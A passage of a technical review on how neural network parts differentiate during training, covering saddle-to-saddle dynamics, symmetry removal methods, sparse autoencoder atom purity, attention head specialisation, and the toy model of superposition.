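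The argument starts with a network that is too narrow for its task. For example, a network with one hidden unit might train until it can improve no further, so that its gradient is zero but its loss is not. A network with two hidden units computes the same function if both units have the original unit's incoming weights and the original outgoing weight of 2 is split into 0.6 and 1.4. Each gradient in the wider network is then proportional to one in the narrow network, so all of them are zero too. Training the wider network would therefore stop if it reached these weights, which reproduce the narrow network's best solution.

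Splitting a unit in this way works for any activation function. If a unit with zero weights outputs zero, the new unit can instead have zero weights. With ReLU units, the new unit can be a scaled-up or scaled-down copy of an existing one, if the outgoing weights compensate. With linear units, it can be any linear combination of the existing ones. The wide network can usually do better than the narrow one, and under mild conditions the embedded solution is then a saddle. The loss landscape of a network with many units therefore has saddles that correspond to the best networks with one unit, two units, three units and so on.

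The paths between these saddles involve invariant manifolds, which are sets of weight settings that training cannot leave once it is inside. For example, two units with equal weights stay equal. If a unit outputs zero when all its weights are zero, those weights stay at zero, because the gradient for its outgoing weight is proportional to its output and the gradient for its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight. ReLU units whose weights are proportional stay proportional, and linear units that are mixtures of one another remain so. On any of these manifolds, the network behaves like a narrower one. For instance, if one ReLU unit is a half-size copy of another, a single unit with 1.25 times the larger unit's outgoing weight could replace both. Zhang and colleagues call the number of units left after all such replacements the effective width.

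If a small nudge breaks exactly one of these relations between units in a network at a saddle with an effective width of one, the network moves onto a manifold with an effective width of two and cannot leave it. Training then carries it to another point where the gradient is zero, which is a solution of a two-unit network. If two units are too few for the task, this point is normally another saddle, and the process can repeat, with each escape adding one effective unit.

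### Why the network gains one unit at a time

This construction uses a deliberately chosen nudge, whereas random starting weights break all the relations slightly at once. The argument therefore also needs a reason why one departure would grow well ahead of the others.

In a two-layer linear network, the reason lies in the correlations between inputs and correct outputs in the training data. The singular value decomposition splits the matrix of these correlations into pairs, each made up of an input pattern and the output pattern that goes with it. The pair's singular value s measures the strength of the link between them. While the weights are small, their component along a pair grows as e^(st), where t is training time.

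Suppose the singular values are 2 and 1, and the weights start at about 0.001. The stronger component reaches 1 when e^(2t) = 1,000, at t ≈ 3.45. By then the weaker component has grown only by a factor of e^3.45, or about 32, to roughly 0.03. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version, in which the weaker component has size ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the stronger one reaches order 1, where ε is the size of the starting weights. Smaller starting weights separate the components more clearly; with ε at 10⁻⁶, the weaker component would be at 0.001. But if the singular values were 2 and 1.9 and the weights started at 0.001, the weaker component would be at about 0.7, and the two would grow almost together.

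When the loss first falls, every unit's weights have nearly lined up with the strongest pair of directions. The layer is close to a manifold where its effective width is one, and it approaches the corresponding saddle. At this saddle, the network has fitted the component along that pair, and the remaining components determine how long the next plateau lasts. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the weaker component keeps growing at its own rate and reaches order 1 at t ≈ 6.9, taking twice as long as the stronger one.

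Zhang and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units, some linear and some ReLU, to tell two digits apart. The singular value that governs the linear network's second plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5, which look more alike. The plateau was longer for 3 and 5, as the theory predicts. Each time the loss dropped, one more singular value of the first-layer weights grew. The third stayed near zero, so the layer of 1,000 units behaved like a layer of about two.

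### Shared directions or a few active units

In other networks, one unit grows faster than the rest because of its starting weights. Zhang and colleagues show this for units whose output depends on the square of their incoming weights. Linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention used in language models, belongs to this class because each head multiplies two sets of weights together. In these networks, large weights grow disproportionately fast. The simplest equation for such growth is v′ = v², with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). A weight that starts at 0.001 reaches 1 at t = 999, when a weight that started at 0.0005 has only doubled to about 0.001. One unit therefore becomes large while the rest stay near their starting values, and after a plateau another unit grows.

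The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed:

| | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| What separates the stages | unequal singular values in the data | unequal starting weights |
| Adding more units | little effect on the plateaus | shorter plateaus |
| Making the singular values equal | only the initial plateau remains | plateaus shorten but remain |
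| Trained weights | low-rank, shared by all units | sparse, large in a few units |

The last row matters most for the question of modules. After a linear network has learned two links in the data, each unit typically contributes to both, so silencing one unit out of 1,000 would weaken both very slightly. The two links can be separated only as directions in the layer's activity, much as Saha and colleagues found in their recurrent networks. The heads in the self-attention model come much closer to being modules, because silencing an active head removes most of what the network gained in one stage of training, while silencing an idle one changes almost nothing.

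Zhang and colleagues describe the sparse outcome as giving localised or *monosemantic* features, meaning one feature to a unit, and the low-rank outcome as giving distributed or *polysemantic* ones. Superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than units, is one explanation for a unit that responds to several things. But lack of room can't explain why units mix functions in these linear networks, where 1,000 units have only two directions to represent. The label "monosemantic" describes only where a function is located. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a person can state what the active head computes.

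ReLU networks fall between these cases. In a small example that Zhang and colleagues plot, the units' incoming weights lie along one ray from the origin during the plateau and along two rays at the end of training. Units on the same ray respond to the same inputs and differ only in how strongly they respond. No single unit matters much, but the units on one ray together could count as a module, and a person who grouped units by the direction of their incoming weights would find it.

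### Do clones split?

Zhang and colleagues found that the saddles the networks visited in these examples were of the types built from idle units, proportional units or mixtures of these. None was of the type that exists for every activation function, in which a new unit copies an existing unit's incoming weights exactly and the two share its outgoing weight. The saddles therefore don't fit well with the simplest picture of symmetry breaking, in which identical units become different.

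This view needs only a small change to fit self-attention. The idle heads all have weights near zero, so they are still nearly interchangeable. At each stage, one of them becomes active and the rest stay idle. Permutation symmetry therefore does break one step at a time, but it breaks as idle heads become active, and the heads that are already active don't have to split.

Linear networks pose a greater difficulty. At the first saddle after the start, all the units point along the same direction, but their random starting weights have given them different lengths and signs. Swapping two units would change the weights, so under the strict definition the permutation symmetry has already broken and cannot be what breaks at the next stage. A symmetry of directions does remain at this saddle, because the layer's activity uses only one direction, and rotating or reflecting the unused ones leaves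 the weights unchanged. Ziyin and colleagues include such rotations in their list of symmetries and note that the corresponding symmetric states are low-rank. Their hypothesis therefore still holds if "symmetry" covers rotations as well as swaps, and Zhang and colleagues regard their own theory as support for it. But a broken rotation symmetry means that the layer has begun to use another direction, which doesn't show whether any unit has a distinct function.

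### How far the theory reaches

Stepwise learning depends on the starting weights. Large random weights lie far from all the manifolds that keep a network effectively narrow, and networks that start from them generally learn smoothly. As Zhang and colleagues raised the scale of the starting weights, the plateaus shortened gradually. At intermediate scales the network still learned simpler solutions before more complicated ones, but the stages were harder to see in the loss. A network can also learn in steps without starting near a saddle. A linear network that started with large weights of low rank had no initial plateau but reached plateaus later, because it was already close to a narrow manifold.

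The activation function matters too. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a two-layer tanh network with small starting weights first develops rank-one weights, as a linear network does. But two tanh units with proportional weights do not add up to one tanh unit, so no manifold holds the network at an effective width of one. Zhang and colleagues say that their theory can't predict what happens after the first drop, and that tanh networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. The earlier main experiment of Ziyin and colleagues used a tanh network with more layers than the networks that Zhang and colleagues analysed. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but the theory doesn't explain that experiment.

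Theorists have proved that training passes through the whole sequence of saddles only for diagonal linear networks, an especially simple kind, in the limit of very small starting weights. The embedded solutions and invariant manifolds exist in networks of any depth, whereas the analysis of growth rates covers two-layer networks. In simulations, three-layer networks and a small linear transformer also learned in stages. Zhang and colleagues do not know which layers of a deep network gain a unit at each stage, or whether their list of embedded solutions is complete. If the list is incomplete, a plateau in a real training run might not mean that the network is imitating a narrower one.

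Symmetry alone also does not produce the stages. When all the singular values in the data are equal, a linear network goes from zero to full effective width in one step, even though it has the same symmetries as a network that learns in stages. The symmetries create the saddles, but the data and the starting weights determine whether training passes near them. Ziyin and colleagues concede much of this in their list of alternative views, where they accept that most of their examples need symmetry together with something else, such as weight decay or noise, and that some of the same phenomena may occur without symmetry.

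### Removing the symmetry

A more direct test is to take the symmetry away and see what changes. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, do this with a method called syre, which replaces the loss L(θ) with

L(θ + θ₀) + γ·‖θ‖²

where θ₀ is a fixed list of small random numbers. This is equivalent to ordinary training in which weight decay pulls each weight towards its own random target instead of towards zero. Two identical units now have different targets, so they feel different pulls. In the terms used earlier, the method adds the constant h to the equation for the gap. The push is proportional to γ times the typical size of the random numbers, and without weight decay there is no push at all.

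They trained a two-layer ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, starting with some of its hidden units identical. With ordinary training the network stayed trapped, and its performance depended on how many units had started out different. With syre the starting point no longer affected the final loss. This is good causal evidence that exact symmetry can hold a network back. But networks don't normally start with identical units, and in a more ordinary test, ResNet18, a standard image classifier, reached about the same accuracy with and without syre when the random numbers were small.

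The method helped most where training tends to push units back together. With strong weight decay, an ordinary four-layer network ended with low-rank activations and poor accuracy, and syre prevented both. Over a sequence of ten digit-recognition tasks, the rank and accuracy of an ordinary network declined, while those of the syre network did not. In a network trained on unlabelled images, about 70 per cent of the directions in the last layer were almost unused, and a simple classifier that read this layer was right 22.2 per cent of the time. With syre, almost no direction was unused and the accuracy rose to about 32 per cent. The layer before it still gave about 46 per cent, so symmetry accounts for only part of the last layer's weakness. All three results support the claim that restoration limits what trained networks can represent, but they provide less evidence about whether symmetry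 breaking drives ordinary learning.

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, instead changed the design of the network. In one version they fixed some of each unit's incoming weights at random values, in a different pattern for each unit, so that no two units were interchangeable. They then measured the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights. The loss fell steadily in all 300 modified image classifiers but in only 26 per cent of 300 standard ones, and the modified classifiers showed no plateaus along the line.

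This is weaker evidence than it looks that the plateaus come from symmetry, although Ziyin and colleagues cite related results from the same paper as a sign that saddles disappear along with the symmetry. Training does not follow the straight line, so a network can take a curved path past several saddles even if the loss changes smoothly along the straight line between its endpoints. In actual training, the modified networks sometimes took longer than standard ones.

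Lim and colleagues also built a version with an activation function that mixes the units' inputs, and proved that it too removes permutation symmetry. They then averaged the weights of two separately trained networks and measured how much higher the loss was than for the originals. For a wide image classifier, the increase was 2.64 in the standard design, 1.49 with the new activation function and only 0.03 with the fixed weights. The last two designs both remove permutation symmetry but gave very different results, so the symmetry can't be the whole explanation for the increase. The fixed weights were deliberately much larger than normal starting weights, which may have smoothed the loss in other ways. Lim and colleagues did not explore in any depth whether the modified networks were easier to interpret.

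One experiment connects removing symmetry with what a layer represents. In a standard ResNet18, images of the same class end up with almost the same activations in the last hidden layer (neural collapse). When Ziyin and colleagues trained the network with syre, images of the same class kept noticeably different activations. They conclude that neural collapse requires permutation symmetry. But syre also changes where weight decay pulls the weights, so the experiment can't fully separate that effect from the loss of symmetry. If they are right, symmetry makes an image's class easier to read from the layer but erases most of the differences between images within a class.

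## The case that parts become legible when they split

If parts of a network became readable when they separated, researchers could watch for the split during training and study the parts as they formed, instead of searching for them in a finished network. The best evidence for this idea comes from sparse autoencoders, whose atoms a researcher can follow from their random starting weights, and from attention heads in language models, a few of which do jobs that a person can describe in a sentence.

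### When a split becomes possible

Yang starts by fitting a Gaussian mixture model to a network's activations, z, which describes them as several overlapping round clusters. The model acts as a probe with K cluster centres and a shared precision β, which is 1 divided by the variance of each cluster, so a higher precision means tighter clusters. The centres and precision adjust during training, but the probe's gradients never reach the network, so it can't affect what the network learns.

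In the symmetric state, all K centres sit at the average of the activations. If the centres move slightly apart along one of the data's principal axes, the curvature of the probe's loss is

(β/K)·(1 − β·σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that axis. Positive curvature pulls the centres back together. As β rises, the curvature first turns negative along the axis where the activations vary most, at the critical precision

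β_c = 1/λ_max(Cov z)

Cov z is the covariance matrix of the activations, and its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is their variance along the axis where they vary most. The cluster centres separate when λ_max exceeds 1/β, the variance of each cluster. If λ_max is 4, for example, the centres separate when each cluster has a variance of 3 but not when it has a variance of 5.

Yang confirmed the formula to four decimal places on artificial data. When the data formed one round cloud instead of two clumps, the centres separated about 1/27 as far at the same ratio of β to β_c, and in a random direction.

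The K − 1 independent ways to move the centres apart without moving their average all become unstable together. Small differences at the start and the cubic terms in the equations, rather than the formula, therefore determine which centre goes where. Yang infers that the atoms of a sparse autoencoder acquire their identities together in a short period and then tend to keep them, and calls this the "feature lottery".

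The step from cluster centres to atoms is less well supported than the formula. If one axis has the largest variance, only that axis is unstable at β_c, so the centres can separate only along it. They need further splits to spread in other directions, and Yang leaves testing those splits in autoencoders to future work.

Yang's proof that atoms keep their early directions uses a simpler model, in which an atom's displacement grows equally fast in all d dimensions. Its approximation gives a positive result only if the displacement starts at more than √((d − 1)/2) times the noise level. Yang's simulation easily meets this condition because it has 10 dimensions and a displacement about 5 times the noise. In the language-model layer Yang studied, which has 768 dimensions, the displacement would have to start at about 20 times the noise, but Yang did not measure it. The evidence for the lottery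 therefore comes mainly from the experiment.

### Predicting which atoms will be pure

Yang trained an autoencoder with 2,048 atoms on the activations of layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The autoencoder could use only 64 atoms for each token (a word or piece of a word). At about 55 points during the 20,000 training steps, Yang ran 50,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the autoencoder. An automatic tagger had assigned each token to one of 15 word classes, such as noun or verb. Yang took the 100 tokens that activated each atom most strongly and defined the atom's purity as the share that belonged to the most common class among them.

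Yang then ranked the atoms by purity at each point and compared each ranking with the final one. A rank correlation of 0 means the early ranking does not help predict the final one, and 1 means the two are identical.

| Training step | Rank correlation with final purity |
|---|---|
| 46 | 0.03 |
| 178 | 0.06 |
| 261 | 0.16 |
| 464 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

Yang places the start of the split at step 261, when a measure of the spread within classes peaks. Before then, an atom's purity barely predicts its final purity. By step 1,000 the correlation between the two is 0.41, averaged over three runs. The top tenth of atoms by purity at that step finish with an average purity of 0.82, and the bottom tenth finish at 0.47.

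Several checks support the result. An atom that responded only to "the" would have high purity for a trivial reason, so Yang divided the atoms into five groups by how common their tokens were. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 across the groups. With dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 atoms, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.41.

Yang also trained a second kind of autoencoder, which penalises activity instead of limiting the number of active atoms. Its collective split began later, at step 383, and its atoms' patterns of activity also began to settle later, at about the same step. This is the best evidence that the split and the atoms' identities are linked, because changing the training rule delayed both.

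The second half of the table adds little, because anything that changes gradually becomes more like its final state as training nears its end. The early rise from almost zero is more informative, but the correlation of 0.41 at step 1,000 accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in the atoms' final ranks.

### What the twelvefold gain measures

Yang reports that the best early atoms reach about 12 times the purity expected by chance. This figure divides their purity, 0.82, by 1/15, which would be each class's share of the text if all 15 were equally common. But 1/15 is also the lowest purity an atom could have, because the most common of 15 classes always has at least that share. Even the bottom tenth of atoms, at 0.47, have seven times this baseline. Atoms chosen at random would have the purity of an average atom, and the median atom finished at 0.56. Compared with that, early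 selection improves purity by a factor of about 1.5.

Purity is also a coarse measure of meaning. An atom that responded to every noun would score 1 but reveal little about the model. An atom for rivers that responded to "river", "flow" and "muddy" would score much lower, even though a person could easily describe it. Yang accepts that purity misses such atoms. As the dictionary grew from 256 to 8,192 atoms, the median purity fell from 0.73 to 0.37, while the error in reconstructing the model's activations fell about sevenfold. Yang attributes part of the fall in purity to the measure itself, because a larger dictionary can divide words into finer groups than the measure's 15 classes.

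Even a perfect purity score would show only when an atom is active. To find out what the atom contributes to the model, someone would have to predict how altering it would change the model's output, and then check. Yang did not run this kind of test and says one is needed before anyone recommends a dictionary size.

The two kinds of autoencoder also give a reason to doubt that splitting makes atoms legible. Both went through the split, but median purity reached 0.56 in the one that used 64 atoms per token and only 0.33 in the one that used about 1,000. Early differences between atoms help predict which ones will end up purer than the others, but overall purity depends heavily on how many atoms the autoencoder may use at once.

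### The model itself did not split

Because Yang froze the language model, only the autoencoder split in this experiment. Yang also attached the probe directly to Pythia's activations. The activations' variance along their widest axis was about 380 times the average, which put the probe's starting precision about 13 times above the critical value. A small language model that Yang trained from scratch was also above the threshold before training began, so Yang could not observe a crossing in either case. A lower starting precision could have produced one, but its timing would have depended on the value Yang chose. A crossing also doesn't guarantee that a network learns anything useful, since even networks that never generalised crossed the threshold in Yang's grokking experiments.

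*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) studies the model's development more directly. It uses crosscoders, sparse autoencoders trained on several versions of a model at once, to compare the same feature across versions. The study compared versions of Pythia-1B, a larger model of the same family, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Low-level or uninterpretable features faded, and detectors for grammatical categories grew stronger. Some features first responded to single tokens and later to whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

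So the features in a language model can become easier to name as it trains. But these features are directions that may span many units, and comparing three widely spaced versions of the model can't show whether the features became legible at a split or gradually.

### Induction heads

Attention heads are units of the model itself, and the best-known example is the induction head. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the preceding token to each token's representation. The induction head uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier "Ada", and copies it.

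These heads form during a short period of training in which models also become much better at using earlier text in the context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found no scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay that could explain the timing, and the same change appeared when small models were trained on a different dataset. After this period, the models were better at predicting repeated sequences but worse when a repeated token was followed by a different token than before. A copying rule should cause this mistake, so the result supports the description of the heads.

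*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested the mechanism more directly in a small transformer. The loss suddenly fell to nearly zero as induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. When the researchers cut the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output but left their path to the second layer intact, accuracy fell only to 99.98 per cent. By the end of training, then, the first-layer heads mattered only for the information they passed to the second layer. Earlier in training, their direct contribution to the output had also helped to lower the loss.

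In a simplified network and task, researchers can read the mechanism from the weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights. In experiments, only 3 of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. This is strong evidence that a newly formed part can be legible, but it doesn't explain why one head becomes the induction head when a neighbouring head with the same form could have.

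### How sixteen heads became different

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) follows all the attention heads in a small language model through training. The model had two layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. The paper compares the heads using the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low.

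Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within t of the loss at the current weights. The coefficient is

λ = −log₂[V(t/2)/V(t)], as t shrinks to zero

λ is the number of extra bits of information needed to halve the remaining gap in the loss. Suppose the loss rises as the square of the change in each of ten weights. Then V(t) is proportional to t⁵, and λ is 5. If four of the weights stopped affecting the loss, λ would fall to 3. If the loss instead rose as the fourth power of the change in a weight, that weight would add ¼ to λ rather than ½, because the loss would be flatter around the weight's best value.

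The refined version changes the weights of one head and holds the rest of the model fixed. A high value means the head's weights contain a lot of detail that matters to the loss. Wang and colleagues estimated it by moving the head's weights at random near their current values, with a bias towards low loss, and measuring the average rise in the loss. The method assumes the weights are at a minimum, which is usually untrue in the middle of training, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the values themselves.

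The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then diverged. Separately, Wang and colleagues classified the heads by what they did at the end of training. Two attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token, two were induction heads, and the other eleven had memorised common sequences of words. A clustering algorithm that used only the curves found the same groups. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences had higher coefficients than heads that followed simple rules.

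The coefficient also helped predict what a head did. The two induction heads finished training with almost equal values on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. To test this, they replaced each head's output with its average, a form of ablation, and found which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the supposed code head, these involved more punctuation and special characters, which supported the researchers' prediction.

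Some of the other heads were harder to describe. Wang and colleagues ablated each head, collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most, and labelled the head by the pattern that explained the most of them. Matching brackets and similar paired expressions explained 98 per cent of the predictions for one head, but only 23 per cent for another head with the same label. The researchers explained many of the rest by inspecting them by hand. They also say they do not yet fully understand the role of the head that attends to the current token.

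Some heads changed function after they began to differ. At step 8,500, one head helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald", but by step 50,000 it mainly supported bracket matching. The task of predicting "ago" after a phrase such as "one year" moved from a head in the first layer to one in the second. A description that was right soon after the heads diverged could therefore be wrong by the end of training. By contrast, the activity patterns of Yang's atoms settled early, and later training mostly refined them.

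### Do named heads pass ablation tests?

In the small model studied by Wang and colleagues, ablating the main bracket-matching head sharply increased the loss on sentences with brackets. In another test, they removed only the information that this head received from the first-layer heads that had memorised word sequences. This raised the loss on nested brackets at the stage of training when they had predicted that the heads would start to work together, but it had little effect on simple brackets by the end of training. The results support describing the head as a bracket matcher, but its function depends partly on other heads, so a description of it in isolation would be incomplete.

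Ablation supported the claim that induction heads solve the small transformer's task. A larger claim is that they are the main reason language models can learn a new task from examples in their input. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested this larger claim by disabling induction heads and a second kind, function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. It concludes that function-vector heads drive this kind of learning.

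The two groups share few heads, although heads in one group tend to score fairly high on the test for the other. Many heads score low on both tests. The label "induction head" can therefore accurately describe a head's copying but wrongly explain a broader ability.

A fair test also needs a control, because disabling any head may do some damage. In models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compared disabling the 2 per cent of heads in each layer with the highest copying scores with disabling the same number of heads chosen at random. Such tests are needed because an attention pattern that looks like induction isn't enough to show that the model depends on it.

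Researchers can also intervene while heads are forming. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes experiments on language models that fill in missing words. In these models, attention patterns that follow grammatical relations appear before a related capability. Suppressing the patterns delayed the capability. This is better evidence of causation than timing alone, because the experimenters changed the supposed cause.

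### Is this symmetry breaking, or just a sudden change?

The same review says that head specialisation "can be viewed as a form of symmetry breaking", because the heads start out interchangeable and later do different jobs. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the studies of induction heads were designed to explain a sudden improvement. The improvement shows that the model acquired a new mechanism, but not that several heads stayed functionally alike until then and separated as the mechanism formed.

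Heads whose learning coefficients diverge have become different in some respect, but heads with equal coefficients can still differ, as the two induction heads did. The difference between two coefficients therefore can't serve as an order parameter for permutation symmetry.

In an ordinary language model, the distance between two heads' weights is a poor measure of whether they have split, because random starting weights already make it large. A more useful test would compare what the heads do with the same text from the first training step onwards, and repeat the training from different random starts. If the heads in a layer are interchangeable at the start, each should be equally likely to end up with a given job.

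One version of Catteau and colleagues' solvable model has two heads, and the informative token contains two hidden patterns. The first is always the same, while the second is added in some sequences and subtracted in others. Two identical heads can learn the first pattern, but the changing sign prevents them from using the second. If the heads differ, one can detect the first pattern plus the second, and the other can detect the first minus the second.

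The researchers tracked two quantities as the amount of data increased. One is the squared distance between the two heads, which is zero when they are identical and positive once their symmetry has broken. The other measures specialisation by how well each head matches the second pattern. With enough regularisation, both quantities are zero until the data reach a critical amount, and then grow continuously.

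*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies training on the same task. It finds that two heads end up more alike when the constant pattern is stronger, and less alike when the changing pattern is stronger. In tests with two to eight heads, some heads moved further from the average direction when the model had more heads.

The researchers can state each head's job in this model exactly, because they put the two patterns into the data and know what to look for. In their BERT experiment, Catteau and colleagues did not measure how much the heads differed, so it is still unknown whether a broken symmetry between heads produced the grammatical attention patterns.

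## The case that specialised parts stay hard to read

The heads in Catteau and colleagues' solvable model are easy to describe, but they may be an exception. Breaking a symmetry makes units different from one another, but it does not necessarily make them simple. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so a division of labour that a person could follow has no advantage unless it also fits the data better or is faster to learn.

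### Five features, two hidden units

The toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, is small enough to check this by hand. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out its mathematics for six features and two hidden units. The network squeezes six numbers into two and then tries to restore the six:

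f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows, one for each hidden unit, and six columns, one for each feature. Column Wᵢ is an arrow in a plane whose axes are the two hidden units. The list b holds one constant, or bias, for each output. Each training example contains one randomly chosen feature with a strength μ between 0 and 1.

When only feature i is present, with value μ, output j is ReLU(μ·Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). This should equal μ when j is i and zero otherwise. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so if the biases are zero, two features don't interfere when their arrows, Wᵢ and Wⱼ, are at least 90 degrees apart. A plane has room for four such arrows. With four arrows of length 1 arranged in a square, the model therefore recovers four features perfectly and does not represent the other two.

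Chen and colleagues prove that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient is zero. How much two features disturb each other depends only on the lengths of their arrows and the angle between them. In a regular polygon, each arrow has neighbours at equal angles on both sides, so their sideways pushes on it cancel. That leaves one length and one bias to adjust until the loss stops falling. An idle feature can have an arrow of length zero and a negative bias. Its output is then always zero, and small changes to its weights don't lower the loss.

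In several runs, training moved from a square to a pentagon. In the square, two features have no arrow. The output for one is zero, and for the other it is always 1/12, the average strength of a feature that appears in one example out of six. If we count the error from ignoring a feature completely as 1, guessing its average gives an error of 0.875, so the two features together add 1.875. In the pentagon, only one feature has no arrow, which adds 1, and crowding adds about 0.047 for each of the other five. The total error falls to about 1.24. Dividing these totals by 18 gives the losses that Chen and colleagues report, 0.10417 and 0.06874.

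The pentagon's arrows are 72 degrees apart and 1.17 long, and the bias is −0.28. A feature at full strength produces 1.09 at its own output, 0.14 at each neighbour's, and 0 at the other two. Below about two-thirds strength, it also produces 0 at its neighbours' outputs.

An analyst can read all of this from the weights, but neither hidden unit represents a single feature. If one arrow lies along the first unit's axis, that unit's activity is 1.17, 0.36, 0.36, −0.95 and −0.95 for the five features at full strength. Rotating the whole pentagon changes these numbers without changing the network's output. The transition gave a fifth feature its own direction by adding it to the mixture that the two units already carried.

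### More training or more data

Chen and colleagues call a transition dynamical if it happens while a network trains on a fixed dataset, and Bayesian if it happens as the dataset grows. For any number of examples n, Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, and the most probable polygon is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n·L + λ·ln n + c

L is the loss, λ is the local learning coefficient described earlier, and c is a constant that mainly reflects a preference for small weights. The pentagon has a λ of 7. The hexagon, which represents all six features, has a λ of 8.5, because two more weights and one more bias must take exact values, and each adds ½ to λ.

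With 300 examples, the hexagon's lower loss gives it an advantage of about 6 points, but its higher λ and c add a penalty of about 11, so the pentagon is more probable. With 1,000 examples, the advantage is about 21 points and the penalty about 13, so the hexagon is more probable. According to the formula, the switch happens at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the probability distribution and found that it happened between 600 and 700.

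Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent take a network from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though they trained on 1,000 examples, enough to make the hexagon more probable. They suggest that such a move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. The move from the square to the pentagon occurs both during training and in the Bayesian posterior, where the formula puts it at about 380 examples.

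They conjecture that every dynamical transition has a Bayesian counterpart, but their analysis was inconclusive for two of the transitions they observed. The training evidence is also selective. In one set of experiments, they started the networks close to a square to make transitions easier to see, and only a minority of the 30 runs had a transition. Wang and colleagues' study of attention heads later extended the approach to a language model, for which no catalogue of critical points exists.

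### Why sharing can be faster than separating

The toy model's hidden units have no activation function, so nothing ties a feature to a particular unit. ReLU units each switch on or off separately, which might encourage each one to take on its own role. But Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, found that ReLU units can also end up sharing roles.

For any one example, a ReLU network is linear, with some of its units switched off. Jarvis and colleagues therefore replace it with a gated linear network, in which separate gates specify which parts are active for which examples. They look for the smallest set of gating patterns that reproduces the ReLU network's behaviour throughout training, because giving every unit its own gate would always work but would explain nothing. Units with the same pattern form a pathway, and each pathway learns like a linear network trained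 only on the examples for which its gate is open.

In the main task, the input names an object and one of three contexts. The network must list the properties that the object has in every context, along with those it has only in the current one. The trained network had no units that were active in only one context, although a designer might give each context its own group of units. Its behaviour matched that of four pathways, one always active and the other three each active in two contexts. Every pathway contributed to all the outputs, including properties that were wrong for the current context, and other pathways cancelled these errors.

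Learning speed explains the sharing, because a linear pathway learns a link faster when its singular value s is larger. If an object has a property in all three contexts, a pathway open in all three receives three times as much evidence for the link as a pathway open in one. For that link alone, s is three times as large and learning takes a third of the time. Jarvis and colleagues prove that removing inputs or outputs from a pathway cannot increase its largest s, so pathways that use all available inputs and outputs learn fastest.

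This argument doesn't settle whether the other pathways should serve one context or two. Jarvis and colleagues ruled out most of the alternatives mathematically and simulated the two that remained. The version with pathways active in two contexts learned faster, and only that version matched the ReLU network. With four and five contexts, these pathways were active in all contexts but one, so the sharing increased. Adding a second hidden layer did not remove the sharing.

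The result also exposes a weakness in double dissociation, the standard test of specialisation. If the contexts are A, B and C, silencing the pathway active in A and B would damage performance in A but not in C. Silencing the pathway active in B and C would do the reverse. An experimenter who tested only A and C would find a perfect double dissociation and might label the pathways "the A module" and "the C module". Testing B would show that both labels are wrong.

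The units are hard to read one at a time, but a person can still describe the network as four pathways. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that reusing units and having modules are more compatible than researchers had thought. They acknowledge that the description helps only when there are few pathways, since a long list of pathways would be as hard to understand as a long list of units. They designed their task to have a clear structure, and nobody knows how many pathways a language model would need.

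### One skull, two networks

A more pessimistic view is that gradient descent often produces parts with no simple description at any level. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured when separate pieces of the network handle what should be a single concept, and entangled when functions that should be independent interfere with one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent regularities separate.

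Kumar and colleagues draw their evidence from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network drew each image by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Visitors picked the images they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and wiring of their networks to produce the next generation. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. The researchers converted the skull's network into an ordinary layered one. They then gave a copy of it new random weights and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same picture, and the two outputs looked identical.

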